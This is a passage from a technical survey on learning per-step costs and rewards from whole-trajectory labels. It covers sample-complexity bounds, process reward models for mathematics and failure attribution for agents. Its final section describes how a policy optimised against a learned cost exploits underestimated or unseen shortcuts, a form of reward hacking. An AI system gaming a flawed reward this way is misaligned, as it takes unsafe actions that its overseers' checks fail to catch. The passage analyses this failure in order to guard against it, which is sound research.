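ignoring logarithms and a term that does not grow with $\sqrt K$. The factor $F$ measures how flat the logistic curve can be. It is about 150 when $B=5$ and about 22,000 when $B=10$, for the same reason that labels reveal little about drives far from the budget.

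Chatterji and colleagues need only accurate predictions of the success probability, so the theorem does not require the labels to determine $w$. For example, one choice of features gives every combination of step number, state and action its own weight. We can then add a constant to all the weights at each step, and if these constants sum to zero, the predictions do not change.

Their result has two practical limits. The best policy may need to remember earlier steps, because the logistic curve makes the value of a further step depend on the total so far. Finding such a policy may also take too much computation. Chatterji and colleagues have an efficient algorithm only for the case where the features are sums over steps and the agent can explore all of them, and its regret grows somewhat faster. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends the model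 from two grades to several, which carry more information than a pass/fail label and are easier for people to give than an exact number.

### The price of one number per trajectory

Ren and Xie summarise two results from 2025 that led to their own. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie studied an agent that cannot experiment and must learn from recorded trajectories. They showed that regression on recorded outcomes can produce usable step rewards, and that the number of trajectories required depends on how well the data cover individual states and actions, not whole trajectories. Under suitable assumptions, learning from outcome labels then requires at most a polynomial factor in $H$ more trajectories than learning from step labels. Chen, Jia and colleagues studied an agent that collects its own data. Their optimistic algorithm needs about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$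 of the best policy, where $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is a coverage coefficient. They also found problems in which outcome feedback requires exponentially more episodes than step feedback.

Ren and Xie determine more exactly how much harder it is to learn from recorded data when only totals are available. They use the noisy totals described earlier, with mean step rewards between 0 and 1 and labels between 0 and $H$. They assume that the learner's set of candidate reward functions contains the true one, and that its value functions can represent the quantities the algorithm must estimate.

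The OPAC algorithm alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. To evaluate a policy, it searches for a reward function and a value function that make the policy look as poor as possible compared with the recorded actions. It penalises reward functions whose sums do not match the labels and value functions that are inconsistent with the reward function. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. The pessimistic evaluation discourages the policy from relying on steps that the data cover poorly.

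With $n$ trajectories and enough iterations, OPAC comes within about $H^2\sqrt{M/n}$ of the best policy, where $M$ is now the coverage ratio of that policy. To come within $\varepsilon$, it needs about $H^4M/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories in general. When rewards are observed at every step, the lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller by a factor of $H$. For a fixed number of trajectories, this is a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the error.

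The problem behind the lower bound is a chain of $H$ states. The agent always moves to the next state, so there is nothing to learn about transitions. At each state, it chooses between two actions with mean rewards of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and $(1-\Delta)/2$, without knowing which is better. The recorded actions are random, so $M=2$.

A learner can choose between the two actions at a state by comparing the average labels of the trajectories that contain each action. These averages differ by $\Delta$. In Ren and Xie's construction, the label is always either 0 or $H$, with probabilities that give the right mean. Its standard deviation is about $H/2$, so the difference between the averages has a random error of about $H/\sqrt n$. If $\Delta$ is smaller than this error, the learner cannot tell which action is better, and a policy that chooses badly throughout the chain is worse by about $H\Delta=H^2/\sqrt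 n$.

The same calculation shows how much depends on the noise. The numbers in the last column are for $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=5$, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback in the chain | Standard deviation of the noise | Trajectories needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step's reward, 0 or 1 | 1/2 per step | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 |
| Sum of those rewards | $\sqrt H/2$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 40,000 |
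| A label of 0 or $H$ | $H/2$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 4,000,000 |
| Exact sum of the mean rewards | 0 | Slightly more than $H$ | Just over 100 |

Only the third row is Ren and Xie's theorem. The second row uses the kind of noise that Efroni and colleagues assume. A learner whose automatic monitor reports nearly exact totals can therefore do far better than the general bound suggests.

The label of 0 or $H$ is equivalent to a pass/fail label. If a supervisor rejects each drive with probability equal to the drive's total cost divided by $H$, those rejections provide the same information, so OPAC's guarantee covers that supervisor too. For a passenger with a firm budget, however, the chance of rejection is near 0 for most drives below the budget and near 1 for most drives above it.

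Ren and Xie extend OPAC to comparisons between two trajectories, and describe the dependence on $H$ as unchanged up to constants of the comparison model. But those constants depend on $H$. For a supervisor who follows the logistic noise model, they multiply the guaranteed error by at least about $2H$, and by much more if the supervisor is very reliable, because a supervisor who rarely makes mistakes gives little information about how far apart two totals are.

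### Any-unsafe labels can require exponentially many trajectories

Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which one failed step makes the whole trajectory fail. Each step reward is 0 or 1, and the outcome is their product, so it equals 1 only if every step succeeds. If success means that a step was safe, this outcome is the any-unsafe label, and the aim is to maximise the probability that every step is safe.

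Their example is again a chain with two actions per state and random recorded actions. One action at each state is safe, so exactly one of the $2^H$ possible trajectories passes. Nearly every label is a rejection, which rules out only the trajectory it belongs to. Ren and Xie prove that, for any learner, the worst-case shortfall in the probability of success is at least

$$\frac14\Big(1-\frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\Big).$$

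With 20 steps and 262,144 recorded trajectories, this is still 1/8. The coverage ratio for states and actions is only 2, but the labels are uninformative unless the data include the one safe trajectory.

The argument about totals does not apply here, because the labels do not determine the totals. If the supervisor instead counted the unsafe steps exactly, slightly more than 20 random trajectories would usually be enough to identify the safe action at every state.

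Checkpoint labels alone would not solve the problem either. If the supervisor labels every prefix, each recorded trajectory reveals the safe action at every step up to and including the first unsafe one. But only about one in 500,000 random trajectories avoids an unsafe action for 19 steps. An agent that can collect its own data would need at most 20 episodes, because it can repeat the actions already known to be safe and then try an action at the next step. TraCeS has this advantage over a method with fixed recordings because it combines checkpoints with new trajectories from an improving policy.

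Recorded driving is usually much safer than random actions, so a useful share of drives may pass. But if each step has an independent 50% chance of being safe, only about one 100-step drive in $10^{30}$ passes. For any-unsafe labels, good coverage therefore requires enough accepted trajectories, not just enough examples of each action.

Ren and Xie use two coefficients to describe when such problems are tractable. The reward process coefficient compares how much two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ differ at individual steps with how much their outcomes $R$ differ:

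$$\kappa_\mu=\sup_{r\ne r'}\frac{\sum_t\mathbb E_\mu\big[(r_t-r'_t)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2\big]}.$$

A large $\kappa_\mu$ means that very different step rewards produce almost the same outcomes. In the 20-step chain, two reward functions can disagree about the safe action at every state but give different outcomes for only two of the $2^{20}$ trajectories. This makes $\kappa_\mu$ at least $20\times2^{19}$, or about 10 million.

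The Bellman inverse coefficient, $\chi_\mu$, measures a loss of information during planning. An algorithm plans backwards from the end of a trajectory, and in all-success tasks it multiplies each step's reward by the estimated chance that all later steps succeed. If that chance is small, even a large difference in the step's reward barely changes the plan. If it is always at least $v$, then $\chi_\mu\le1/v^2$, which is 4 for $v=0.5$ and 10,000 for $v=0.01$. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Ren and Xie's bound on the error is of order

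$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_\mu H^2M}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\chi_\mu H^4}{n}},$$

provided that the learner knows how step rewards combine and that the rule has a suitable recursive form. Products have this form, but a supervisor who judges a drive only by its worst moment does not follow such a rule.

A finite $\kappa_\mu$ is a demanding condition because it implies that the step rewards are identifiable from the outcomes wherever there is data. Ordinary totals can violate it, since different splits can have the same sum, but Ren and Xie show separately that this does not harm the learner. Budget labels also violate it whenever the costs have slack, as in the x and y example. But a learner that only needs to produce passing trajectories doesn't have to resolve that slack, so an infinite $\kappa_\mu$ does not prove that the problem is hard.

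### Policies that are safe under every fitting cost

A learner can keep every cost function that fits the labels and accept a policy only if its expected cost is within the budget under all of them. If the supervisor makes no mistakes, the true cost function is among them, so any accepted policy is safe, however few labels there are.

In the x and y example, the budget is 3 and the true costs are 1 and 2. The labels restrict the costs to the region $0.75<c_x\le1$ and $1.5<c_y\le3-c_x$. The table gives the limit of each policy's expected cost over this region.

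| Policy | True expected cost | Highest cost that fits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| y, y half the time, otherwise x | 2.5 | 2.625 | Accept |
| y, y, y half the time, otherwise x | 3.5 | 3.75 | Refuse |
| y, y half the time, otherwise y | 3 | 3.375 | Refuse |

The learner from the earlier section that settled on $c_y=1.6$ would have allowed the policy in the middle row. A cautious learner would reject the policy in the last row, even though it is within the budget. The first policy is acceptable only because the constraint is on expected cost, since the supervisor would reject half of its trajectories.

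Some safe policies are easy to recognise without calculating the region. A policy is safe under every fitting cost if its expected count for each step is no higher than the average count in some mixture of accepted trajectories. For example, the policy in the first row takes y once and x half a time on average, and the accepted trajectory x, y contains each step once. If a step occurs in no accepted trajectory, the labels put no upper limit on its cost, so the policy must avoid it. With any-unsafe labels, acceptance shows that every step in a trajectory is safe, so the policy must use only steps that appear in accepted trajectories.

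### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use weak feedback to select safe recordings and then train a policy to imitate them. Their method uses a supervisor's judgments of which of two short segments is safer, along with 200 budget labels for whole trajectories. It never reads the step costs. In the experiments, the benchmark's cost function supplies both kinds of feedback, so the results do not show how human error would affect the method.

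The method has four stages:

1. A neural network learns a safety value for each state from the comparisons. The loss depends only on the sum of the values over each segment.
2. Each recorded trajectory receives the average value of its states as its score.
3. The 200 labels determine how high a score a trajectory needs for selection.
4. A policy learns to imitate the selected trajectories, a method called behavior cloning.

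To set the threshold, the method starts with the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores and tests whether at most a quarter of them are unsafe. It keeps lowering the threshold until a test fails. Suppose 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories belong to the top 15% of a large data set. The first test succeeds if no more than four of those 30 are unsafe, because a result that low would occur less than 10% of the time if more than a quarter of the selection were unsafe. If the first test fails, the method returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

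The method guarantees that at most 10% of runs will certify a selection in which more than 25% of trajectories are unsafe. This guarantee applies to the training data, not to the policy, and it doesn't bound the average cost of the selected trajectories. For example, if three quarters of them cost 20 and the rest cost 100, the average is 40, which is above a budget of 25.

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on fifteen tasks, with five runs each. The table shows average costs for some of the tasks, with rewards in brackets.

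| Task | Budget | Imitating all recordings | Imitating all truly safe recordings | Certified Safety Curation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 106 (2,596) | 3 (2,170) | 3 (2,124) |
| Hopper | 20 | 131 (993) | 18 (365) | 3 (998) |
| Swimmer | 20 | 92 (120) | 37 (119) | 59 (116) |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 36.9 (17.5) | 12.6 (10.4) | 8.7 (7.2) |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 66.6 (11.7) | 32.9 (6.0) | 28.4 (4.4) |

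The method's policies had an average cost within the budget in twelve tasks. Imitating all truly safe recordings also succeeded in twelve, but it requires a label for every trajectory. The method issued certificates in only four tasks, and all four resulting policies were safe. The other eight safe policies came from uncertified selections.

The experiments also illustrate how a learner can succeed without determining the values of individual steps. Haroon and Fleming trained several networks on the same comparisons. The networks ranked whole trajectories reliably, and each selected safe ones about as precisely as their average did. But they scored individual steps differently, and the overlap between their top 1% of steps ranged from 39% to 92%, depending on the task and run. These differences are expected because the comparisons constrain only sums of step values.

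Knowing the exact step costs did not help a learner that used them poorly. In a separate test on nine tasks, Haroon and Fleming gave more weight to the safer actions in the recordings, one step at a time. They replaced the learned values used for this weighting with the true step costs, and then with the true discounted future costs. Neither replacement improved on the learned values on any task. At least one of them led to a cost of 235 in HalfCheetah and 169 in Ant, where the budget was 20. Haroon and Fleming explain that avoiding a hazard takes several coordinated steps, and weighting each step separately breaks up that sequence. The learned values also spread the cost of a violation to nearby states, which provides a warning that the exact step costs lack.

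Haroon and Fleming also trained a classifier on only the 200 pass/fail labels, without the segment comparisons. It led to safe policies in eleven tasks, compared with twelve for the full method, a difference too small to rank the two. Replacing the labels with numerical costs for the same number of trajectories brought no improvement, plausibly because the classifier only has to separate recorded trajectories within the budget from those over it, and pass/fail labels already provide that information. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the certificate distinguishes their method more than the accuracy of its scores or the richness of its feedback. Numerical totals should help more when a learner must predict the cost of new combinations of steps, as in Ren and Xie's chain.

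## Step scores learned from final answers in language models

A language model usually writes its solution to a mathematics problem in steps, and a program can compare the final answer with a reference answer. The solution is then a trajectory with one pass/fail label. Researchers also want a score for each step to choose among several solutions, guide a search or train the model, and they call a model that supplies these scores a process reward model. Experts can judge a step of algebra far more easily than the danger of a swerve, so we can compare the learned scores with human labels for each step.

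### What experts found in the solutions

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models to grade-school problems from GSM8K and to competition and Olympiad problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or reported that there was none. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers dropped any solution on which no three experts agreed, which contributed to an overall discard rate of about 30%.

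The experts marked only the first error because later steps are hard to judge. A later step may apply valid algebra to a number that an earlier step got wrong. However, once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, just as a violation in TraCeS cannot be undone.

If the final answer were right exactly when every step was right, each mark would be an any-unsafe label, for which Ren and Xie proved that learning can require exponentially many trajectories. But many solutions reach the right answer through a wrong step:

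| Source | Right-answer solutions that contain a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

The opposite mismatch, a wrong answer without a wrong step, occurred in fewer than 1% of cases. A right answer does not guarantee that the steps leading to it were correct, and on the hardest problems it is weak evidence that they were.

Zheng and colleagues measure how often a scorer finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it reports no error in a correct one. The harmonic mean of these two accuracies, the F1 score, is 0 for a scorer that never reports an error.

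### Scoring a step by its continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) popularized the first way to obtain step scores without human step labels. The method cuts a solution off after a step and has a language model, the completer, finish it eight times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer is the step's soft score. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. A scorer then learns to predict these labels for new solutions.

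Suppose the second step of a four-step solution contains an arithmetic mistake, but five of eight continuations correct it and reach the right answer. The step's soft score is $5/8=0.625$. These counts and those for the other steps are invented.

| Step | Expert's judgement | Successful continuations | Soft score | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the right equation | Correct | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
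| 2. Makes an arithmetic mistake | First error | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 3. Builds on the mistaken result | After the first error | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4. States a wrong answer | After the first error | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The expert marks step 2. A cutoff of one half on the soft scores marks step 3, which also has the largest drop, and the hard labels mark step 4.

More continuations would not remove the disagreement. Let $v$ be the probability that the completer reaches the right answer from a given prefix. The soft score estimates $v$, which, like RUDDER's ideal prediction, is an expected outcome under a particular policy. A better completer might recover from the mistake in step 2 every time, which would raise the step's score to 1 even though the step is still wrong. The hard label estimates only whether $v$ is above 0. If $v=0.1$ after a wrong step, the step gets a label of 1 with probability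 $1-0.9^8\approx57\%$ from eight continuations and 99.9% from 64. If $v=0.1$ after a correct step in a hard problem, eight continuations give the step a label of 0 43% of the time.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes both kinds of mistake and adds that models that check and correct their own work make wrong steps look right more often. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that continuation labels agree poorly with human labels, regardless of how many continuations are used or how capable the completer is.

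The method also takes a lot of computation. In *Beyond the First Error*, eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation with a binary search, which tests the middle of the solution first, then searches the later half if any continuation succeeds and the earlier half if none does. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16. In the example above, the search would still end at step 4.

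### Splitting a learned total

The second method needs no continuations. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. They keep one fixed as a reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train the other, $\pi_\theta$, on whole solutions with right or wrong answers. The score of a solution $y$ is

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

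where $y_t$ is step $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training aims to raise this total for right answers and lower it for wrong ones. A language model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for the steps, so the logarithm turns the total into a sum. Each term becomes the score of one step.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum of the scores up to step $t$ equals

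$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big].$$

The equation follows because $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the complete solution, and averaging it over the reference model's continuations gives the ratio for the prefix. So $q_t$ is a forecast of the learned total, with extra weight on the continuations that would score highest. But the equation holds for any two language models that can produce the same texts, even before training. Like the theorem on redistributed costs in RCI, it guarantees only that the parts relate consistently to the total, so the total may still be inaccurate and a low-scoring step may still be correct.

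Yuan and colleagues also prove that $q_t$ lies between the average and the maximum of the learned total over possible continuations. They argue that a value in between may be more accurate, because soft scores tend to underestimate the chance of success and hard labels tend to overestimate it. All three quantities, however, concern how the solution will end.

These scores are close to violation credits in the idealised case where training makes $\pi_\theta$ produce exactly the reference model's successful solutions, in the same proportions. If $v_t$ is the reference model's chance of success after step $t$, the step's score is then $\beta\log(v_t/v_{t-1})$. TraCeS uses the same log ratio, but with the probability that no violation has occurred in place of the chance of success. If the soft scores in the example are accurate, step 2 gets $\beta\log(0.625/0.875)\approx-0.34\beta$ and step 3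 gets $-1.61\beta$. The last step gets minus infinity because it leaves no chance of success. Unlike a violation credit, a step score can be positive, since a good step can raise the chance of success.

### Comparison with human step labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared several sources of step labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. They measured F1 on ProcessBench and ran a best-of-8 test, in which a model writes eight solutions and the scorer selects one. The best-of-8 column gives the share of correct answers, averaged over seven test sets.

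| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model that judges each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human experts | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best F1 with the fewest solutions. The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison of labels, because they use the same solutions. The last three rows have the opposite order on best-of-8, although the differences there are small. A majority vote among the eight answers reached 66.2%, higher than all four scorers.

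The averages combine very different results on easy and hard problems. On the easier GSM8K, training on continuation labels from the Qwen data led to a higher F1 than training on human labels, 74.0 against 68.2. Solutions that reach the right answer rarely contain errors there, so reaching it is a good proxy for correct steps. On the harder Omni-MATH, the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted 95% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 4% of flawed ones.

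Zhang and colleagues also examined the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four sources, while the scorer trained on human labels located it in 38.2%. Two published scorers that use the log-ratio method, EurusPRM Stage 1 and Stage 2, located it in 23.5% and 27.4%. Their F1 scores on the full benchmark were about 31. Both gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, as did the original Math-Shepherd scorer. The final step usually contains the answer, so these step scores partly duplicate a check of the final answer.

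The Qwen team's best scorers combine continuations with a language model that judges each step. A solution stays in the training data only if both methods place the first error at the same step. In a test on the 860,000 solutions, this filter removed about 60%. The resulting scorers reached F1 scores of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, and they beat majority voting on best-of-8. The judge adds information that the final answers do not contain, so these results do not show that final answers alone are enough.

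Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses the scorer to correct its own training labels as it learns, which raised average F1 by up to 27 points over training on the noisy labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports an F1 of only 27.7 for ordinary continuation labels and a higher F1 for a different automatic signal. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still found that the Qwen scorer was the strongest overall in its comparison and that a scorer trained on pseudo-labels had very low F1. It concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors.

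### Searching for the first error directly

Continuations and log ratios both assign credit according to the outcome. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its prefixes contains an error. This assumption makes the problem one of multiple-instance learning, with the solution as the bag and its prefixes as the members.

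The obvious approach uses the highest error probability among a solution's prefixes as the prediction for the whole solution. When Jia and colleagues tried it, the scorer soon gave meaningful predictions only for the last prefix and a trivial value for all the others. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so it is enough to predict the label. Gelo and colleagues' loss for RCI permits the same uninformative result.

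To prevent this, Jia and colleagues use a weighted average in which every prefix counts. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the prefix up to step $t$ contains an error, the prediction for the solution is

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}} .$$

A small temperature $\alpha$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest probabilities, and a large one approaches a plain average. Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough $\alpha$, only the true prefix labels minimize the expected loss, except on prefixes that never occur. Their main condition is that, for some fixed $M$, no set of correct prefixes appears more than $M$ times as often in wrong solutions as in right ones. For a single prefix, this matches Doran and Ray's condition with $\gamma=1/(1+M)$. The condition fails if the model always goes wrong after a certain correct opening, because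 the final answers then cannot show that the opening was correct.

The main experiments use $\alpha=1$, which is probably too large for the theorem. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong only in its last step, and the scorer assigns the correct probability, 0 or 1, to every prefix. With $\alpha=1$, the predicted probability that the solution is wrong is only $e/(e+9)\approx0.23$, so training pushes the scorer to mark correct prefixes as wrong too. With $\alpha=0.2$, the prediction would be 0.94. Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha=1$ because it gave the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so human step labels helped to select the scorer's settings even though it was trained only on final answers.

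All the methods compared used the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same training solutions. The best-of-N column shows the share of right answers, averaged over three solution-writing models and over choosing from 8, 32 or 64 solutions.

| Method | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| Log ratios (Yuan and colleagues) | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| Weighted prefixes (Jia and colleagues) | 40.2 | 55.2% |
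| Majority vote, no scorer | – | 50.2% |

An F1 of 40.2 is a clear improvement, but well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained from human labels with the same starting model. Part of the gap probably arises because some solutions reach the right answer despite wrong steps. In a separate test, Jia and colleagues reduced human step labels to one label per solution, so that a solution passed only if all its steps were correct. A scorer trained on these labels with $\alpha=0.2$ came close to one trained on the step labels. The any-unsafe structure can therefore be enough to locate errors when the labels follow it.

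### Why such scores still improve search and training

When choosing which partial solutions to continue in a search, the chance of success can be more useful than correctness. If a model recovers from a mistake in five out of eight attempts, continuing after the mistake may be better than continuing from a correct step from which it usually fails.

Wang and colleagues found gains both when selecting solutions and when training a model. For selection, DeepSeek-67B wrote 256 solutions per problem. For training, Mistral-7B was trained by reinforcement learning and then wrote one solution per problem. The table shows the share of correct answers.

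| Use | No scorer | One score per solution | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, GSM8K | 88.2% (majority vote) | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Selection, 500 MATH problems | 45.4% (majority vote) | 45.3% | 47.0% |
| Training, GSM8K | 77.9% (before training) | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Training, MATH | 28.6% (before training) | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The relevant comparison is with one score per solution, because both scorers learn from final answers. Step scores did better in every row, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points.

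Yuan and colleagues obtained similar benefits with much less computation. In their best-of-N tests, a log-ratio scorer trained on individual pass/fail labels averaged 48.4%, against 47.8% for their version of Math-Shepherd, which needed almost 39 times as much computation. Training on pairs of right and wrong solutions raised the average to 50.4%. The reference model's probabilities gave 45.8% without scorer training. Math-Shepherd scored higher than the log ratios in Jia and colleagues' comparison, so the ranking depends on the training data and other details of the experiment.

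How a program combines the scores should depend on what they estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that, for scorers trained on continuations, the last step's score selected better solutions than the product or the minimum of all the scores. These scores all forecast the same event. If the chance of success is 0.5 after each of three steps, multiplying the scores gives 0.125, although the chance is still 0.5. The product and the minimum worked better for scorers trained on labels from humans or a judge.

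A similar issue arises in training if the trainer adds up forecasts as rewards. Ten steps that each score 0.9 receive twice the reward of five such steps, so the model may learn to write longer solutions. Rewarding the difference between successive forecasts avoids this because the differences add up to the last forecast minus the first, as in potential shaping. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the scorer on the policy's new solutions, as TraCeS does with its estimator.

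### Finding the step that made an agent fail

Language models also act as agents that search the web, run programs and pass messages to one another. When these agents fail, developers want to find the step that caused the failure, a task called failure attribution. Some methods train on failed trajectories in which people have marked that step, but these labels are expensive.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains only on successful trajectories and learns what normal progress looks like. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) argues that successes carry no signal about the decisive error, and instead learns from failed trajectories without step labels. Its method, SOAP, did better than OAT, which learns only from successes. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores every step and treats the lowest-scoring one as the decisive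 error. It tests this rule on 184 failures in which annotators had marked the earliest critical error.

Blaming a single step for a failure can be wrong even with perfect step scores. Suppose an agent books a hotel in the wrong city and for the wrong date. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a failed booking, so neither is decisive if a decisive mistake is one whose correction would have saved the task. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* makes this objection to definitions based on changing a single step, and allows a set of error steps instead.

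Safety labels for agents often follow the any-unsafe rule. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a detector checks for forbidden events after every action of a computer-using agent. The detector's record identifies the unsafe step, so there is no need to infer it from the trajectory label. When only the trajectory label is available, recent projects have obtained step labels by reading the trajectories. *DreamGuard* (2026) finds the first hazardous action using a language model's initial proposal and two human reviewers. If the record does not show which action that was, the project keeps the trajectory label but excludes the case from its timing measurements.

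*StepSafe* (2026) has a language model mark three points in each unsafe trajectory: the first visible warning, the action that crosses the safety boundary, and the last action at which someone could still prevent the harm. From the warning up to the boundary, a monitor should ask for confirmation. From the boundary to that last action, it should stop the agent. A single "unsafe" label for the trajectory does not determine any of these points, and even a scorer that found the boundary perfectly would not identify the first warning.

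## Uses for which a surrogate cost cannot replace the true cost

A surrogate safety cost, like step scores for language models, can help in training without being accurate at each step. Low and colleagues tested their credits in the same environment and under the same budget that produced the labels, and they kept retraining the estimator. Developers may want to reuse a learned cost after one of these conditions has changed, or to treat it as an explanation of what went wrong.

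### Further optimisation

Suppose a shortcut has a true cost of 10, the budget is 5, and only 1% of recorded drives take the shortcut. A learned cost that predicts the correct total for every other drive but 0 for the shortcut has an average error of only 0.1 on the recordings. If the shortcut is also the fastest route, a policy trained on this cost takes it every time, and the average error on its drives is 10.

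If only one recorded drive in 10,000 took the shortcut, the average error on the recordings would fall to 0.001, but the trained policy would be just as bad. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that low error on the training data does not ensure low regret, so the resulting policy can still be far worse than the best one.

A small enough error helps if the data are fixed and cover everything the policy might do, as in Ren and Xie's bound. But that bound applies to costs that depend only on the current state and action. The estimator in TraCeS also uses a memory of earlier steps, so the data would have to cover combinations of state, memory and action.

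Even when the errors in learned costs average zero, optimisation favours manoeuvres whose costs are underestimated. Suppose 100 manoeuvres each have a true cost of 6, and the learned costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With a budget of 5, about 16 of the manoeuvres appear acceptable although none is, and the lowest learned cost is typically about 3.5. An optimiser that searches for low learned costs will find these manoeuvres.

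The usual remedy is to label new trajectories and retrain the estimator. Once the policy takes the shortcut, the supervisor rejects those drives and the estimator learns to assign them a higher cost. Accordingly, Low and colleagues' theory requires the estimator to be accurate only on the current policy's trajectories. They do not freeze the estimator in any of their additional experiments, so those experiments do not show how much retraining contributes to safety.

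Retraining can correct an error only if the supervisor sees it. TraCeS selects trajectories by the coefficient of variation of their surrogate cost. When a single step accounts for nearly all of that cost, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CV}\approx\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2}-1},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread that the estimator outputs for that step. The size of the predicted cost drops out. On an unfamiliar shortcut, the network may output a small $\sigma$ along with a cost that is far too low, and the program would then not select the drive. Low and colleagues state that the score measures dispersion and is not an estimate of what the model has yet to learn. The novelty rule in RLSF deals with this problem more directly, because Chirra and colleagues expect errors in states that the training data do not contain.

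Low and colleagues suggest collecting labels after deployment, for example when someone identifies a failure. But if people report only failures, every new label is a rejection, and the estimator has no accepted drives from the new situation to compare them with. RCI can't collect new labels. Gelo and colleagues warn that recordings with too many unsafe trajectories can make its policies overly cautious, and that too few safe ones may leave it unclear what the policy should do.

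To run a final audit without relying on the surrogate, a developer can freeze the policy and ask the supervisor to label 29 new drives chosen at random. If the true acceptance rate were below 90%, the chance that all 29 would pass would be less than $0.9^{29}\approx4.7\%$. The audit does not cover a later policy or a different environment.

### A changed environment

Suppose a road has three states: the car's own lane (A), the oncoming lane (B) and the road beyond the pothole (C). Steering out of A costs 3 and leads to B. Steering back from B costs 1 and leads to C, where the drive ends. A learner that receives only the total of 4 could give B a potential of −3 and the other states 0, which changes the two costs to 0 and 4.

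| Situation | Route | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment | A, B, C | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| A drive may now end in the oncoming lane | A, B | 3 | 0 |
| The first attempt to steer back fails on ice | A, B, B, C | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 |

When the drive ends in B, the potential of −3 no longer cancels. With a budget of 2, the learned cost would allow the car to stop in the oncoming lane. On ice, the learned cost of steering back still includes a shaping term for reaching C, although the car has stayed in B. With a budget of 5, the learned cost would rule out an acceptable drive.

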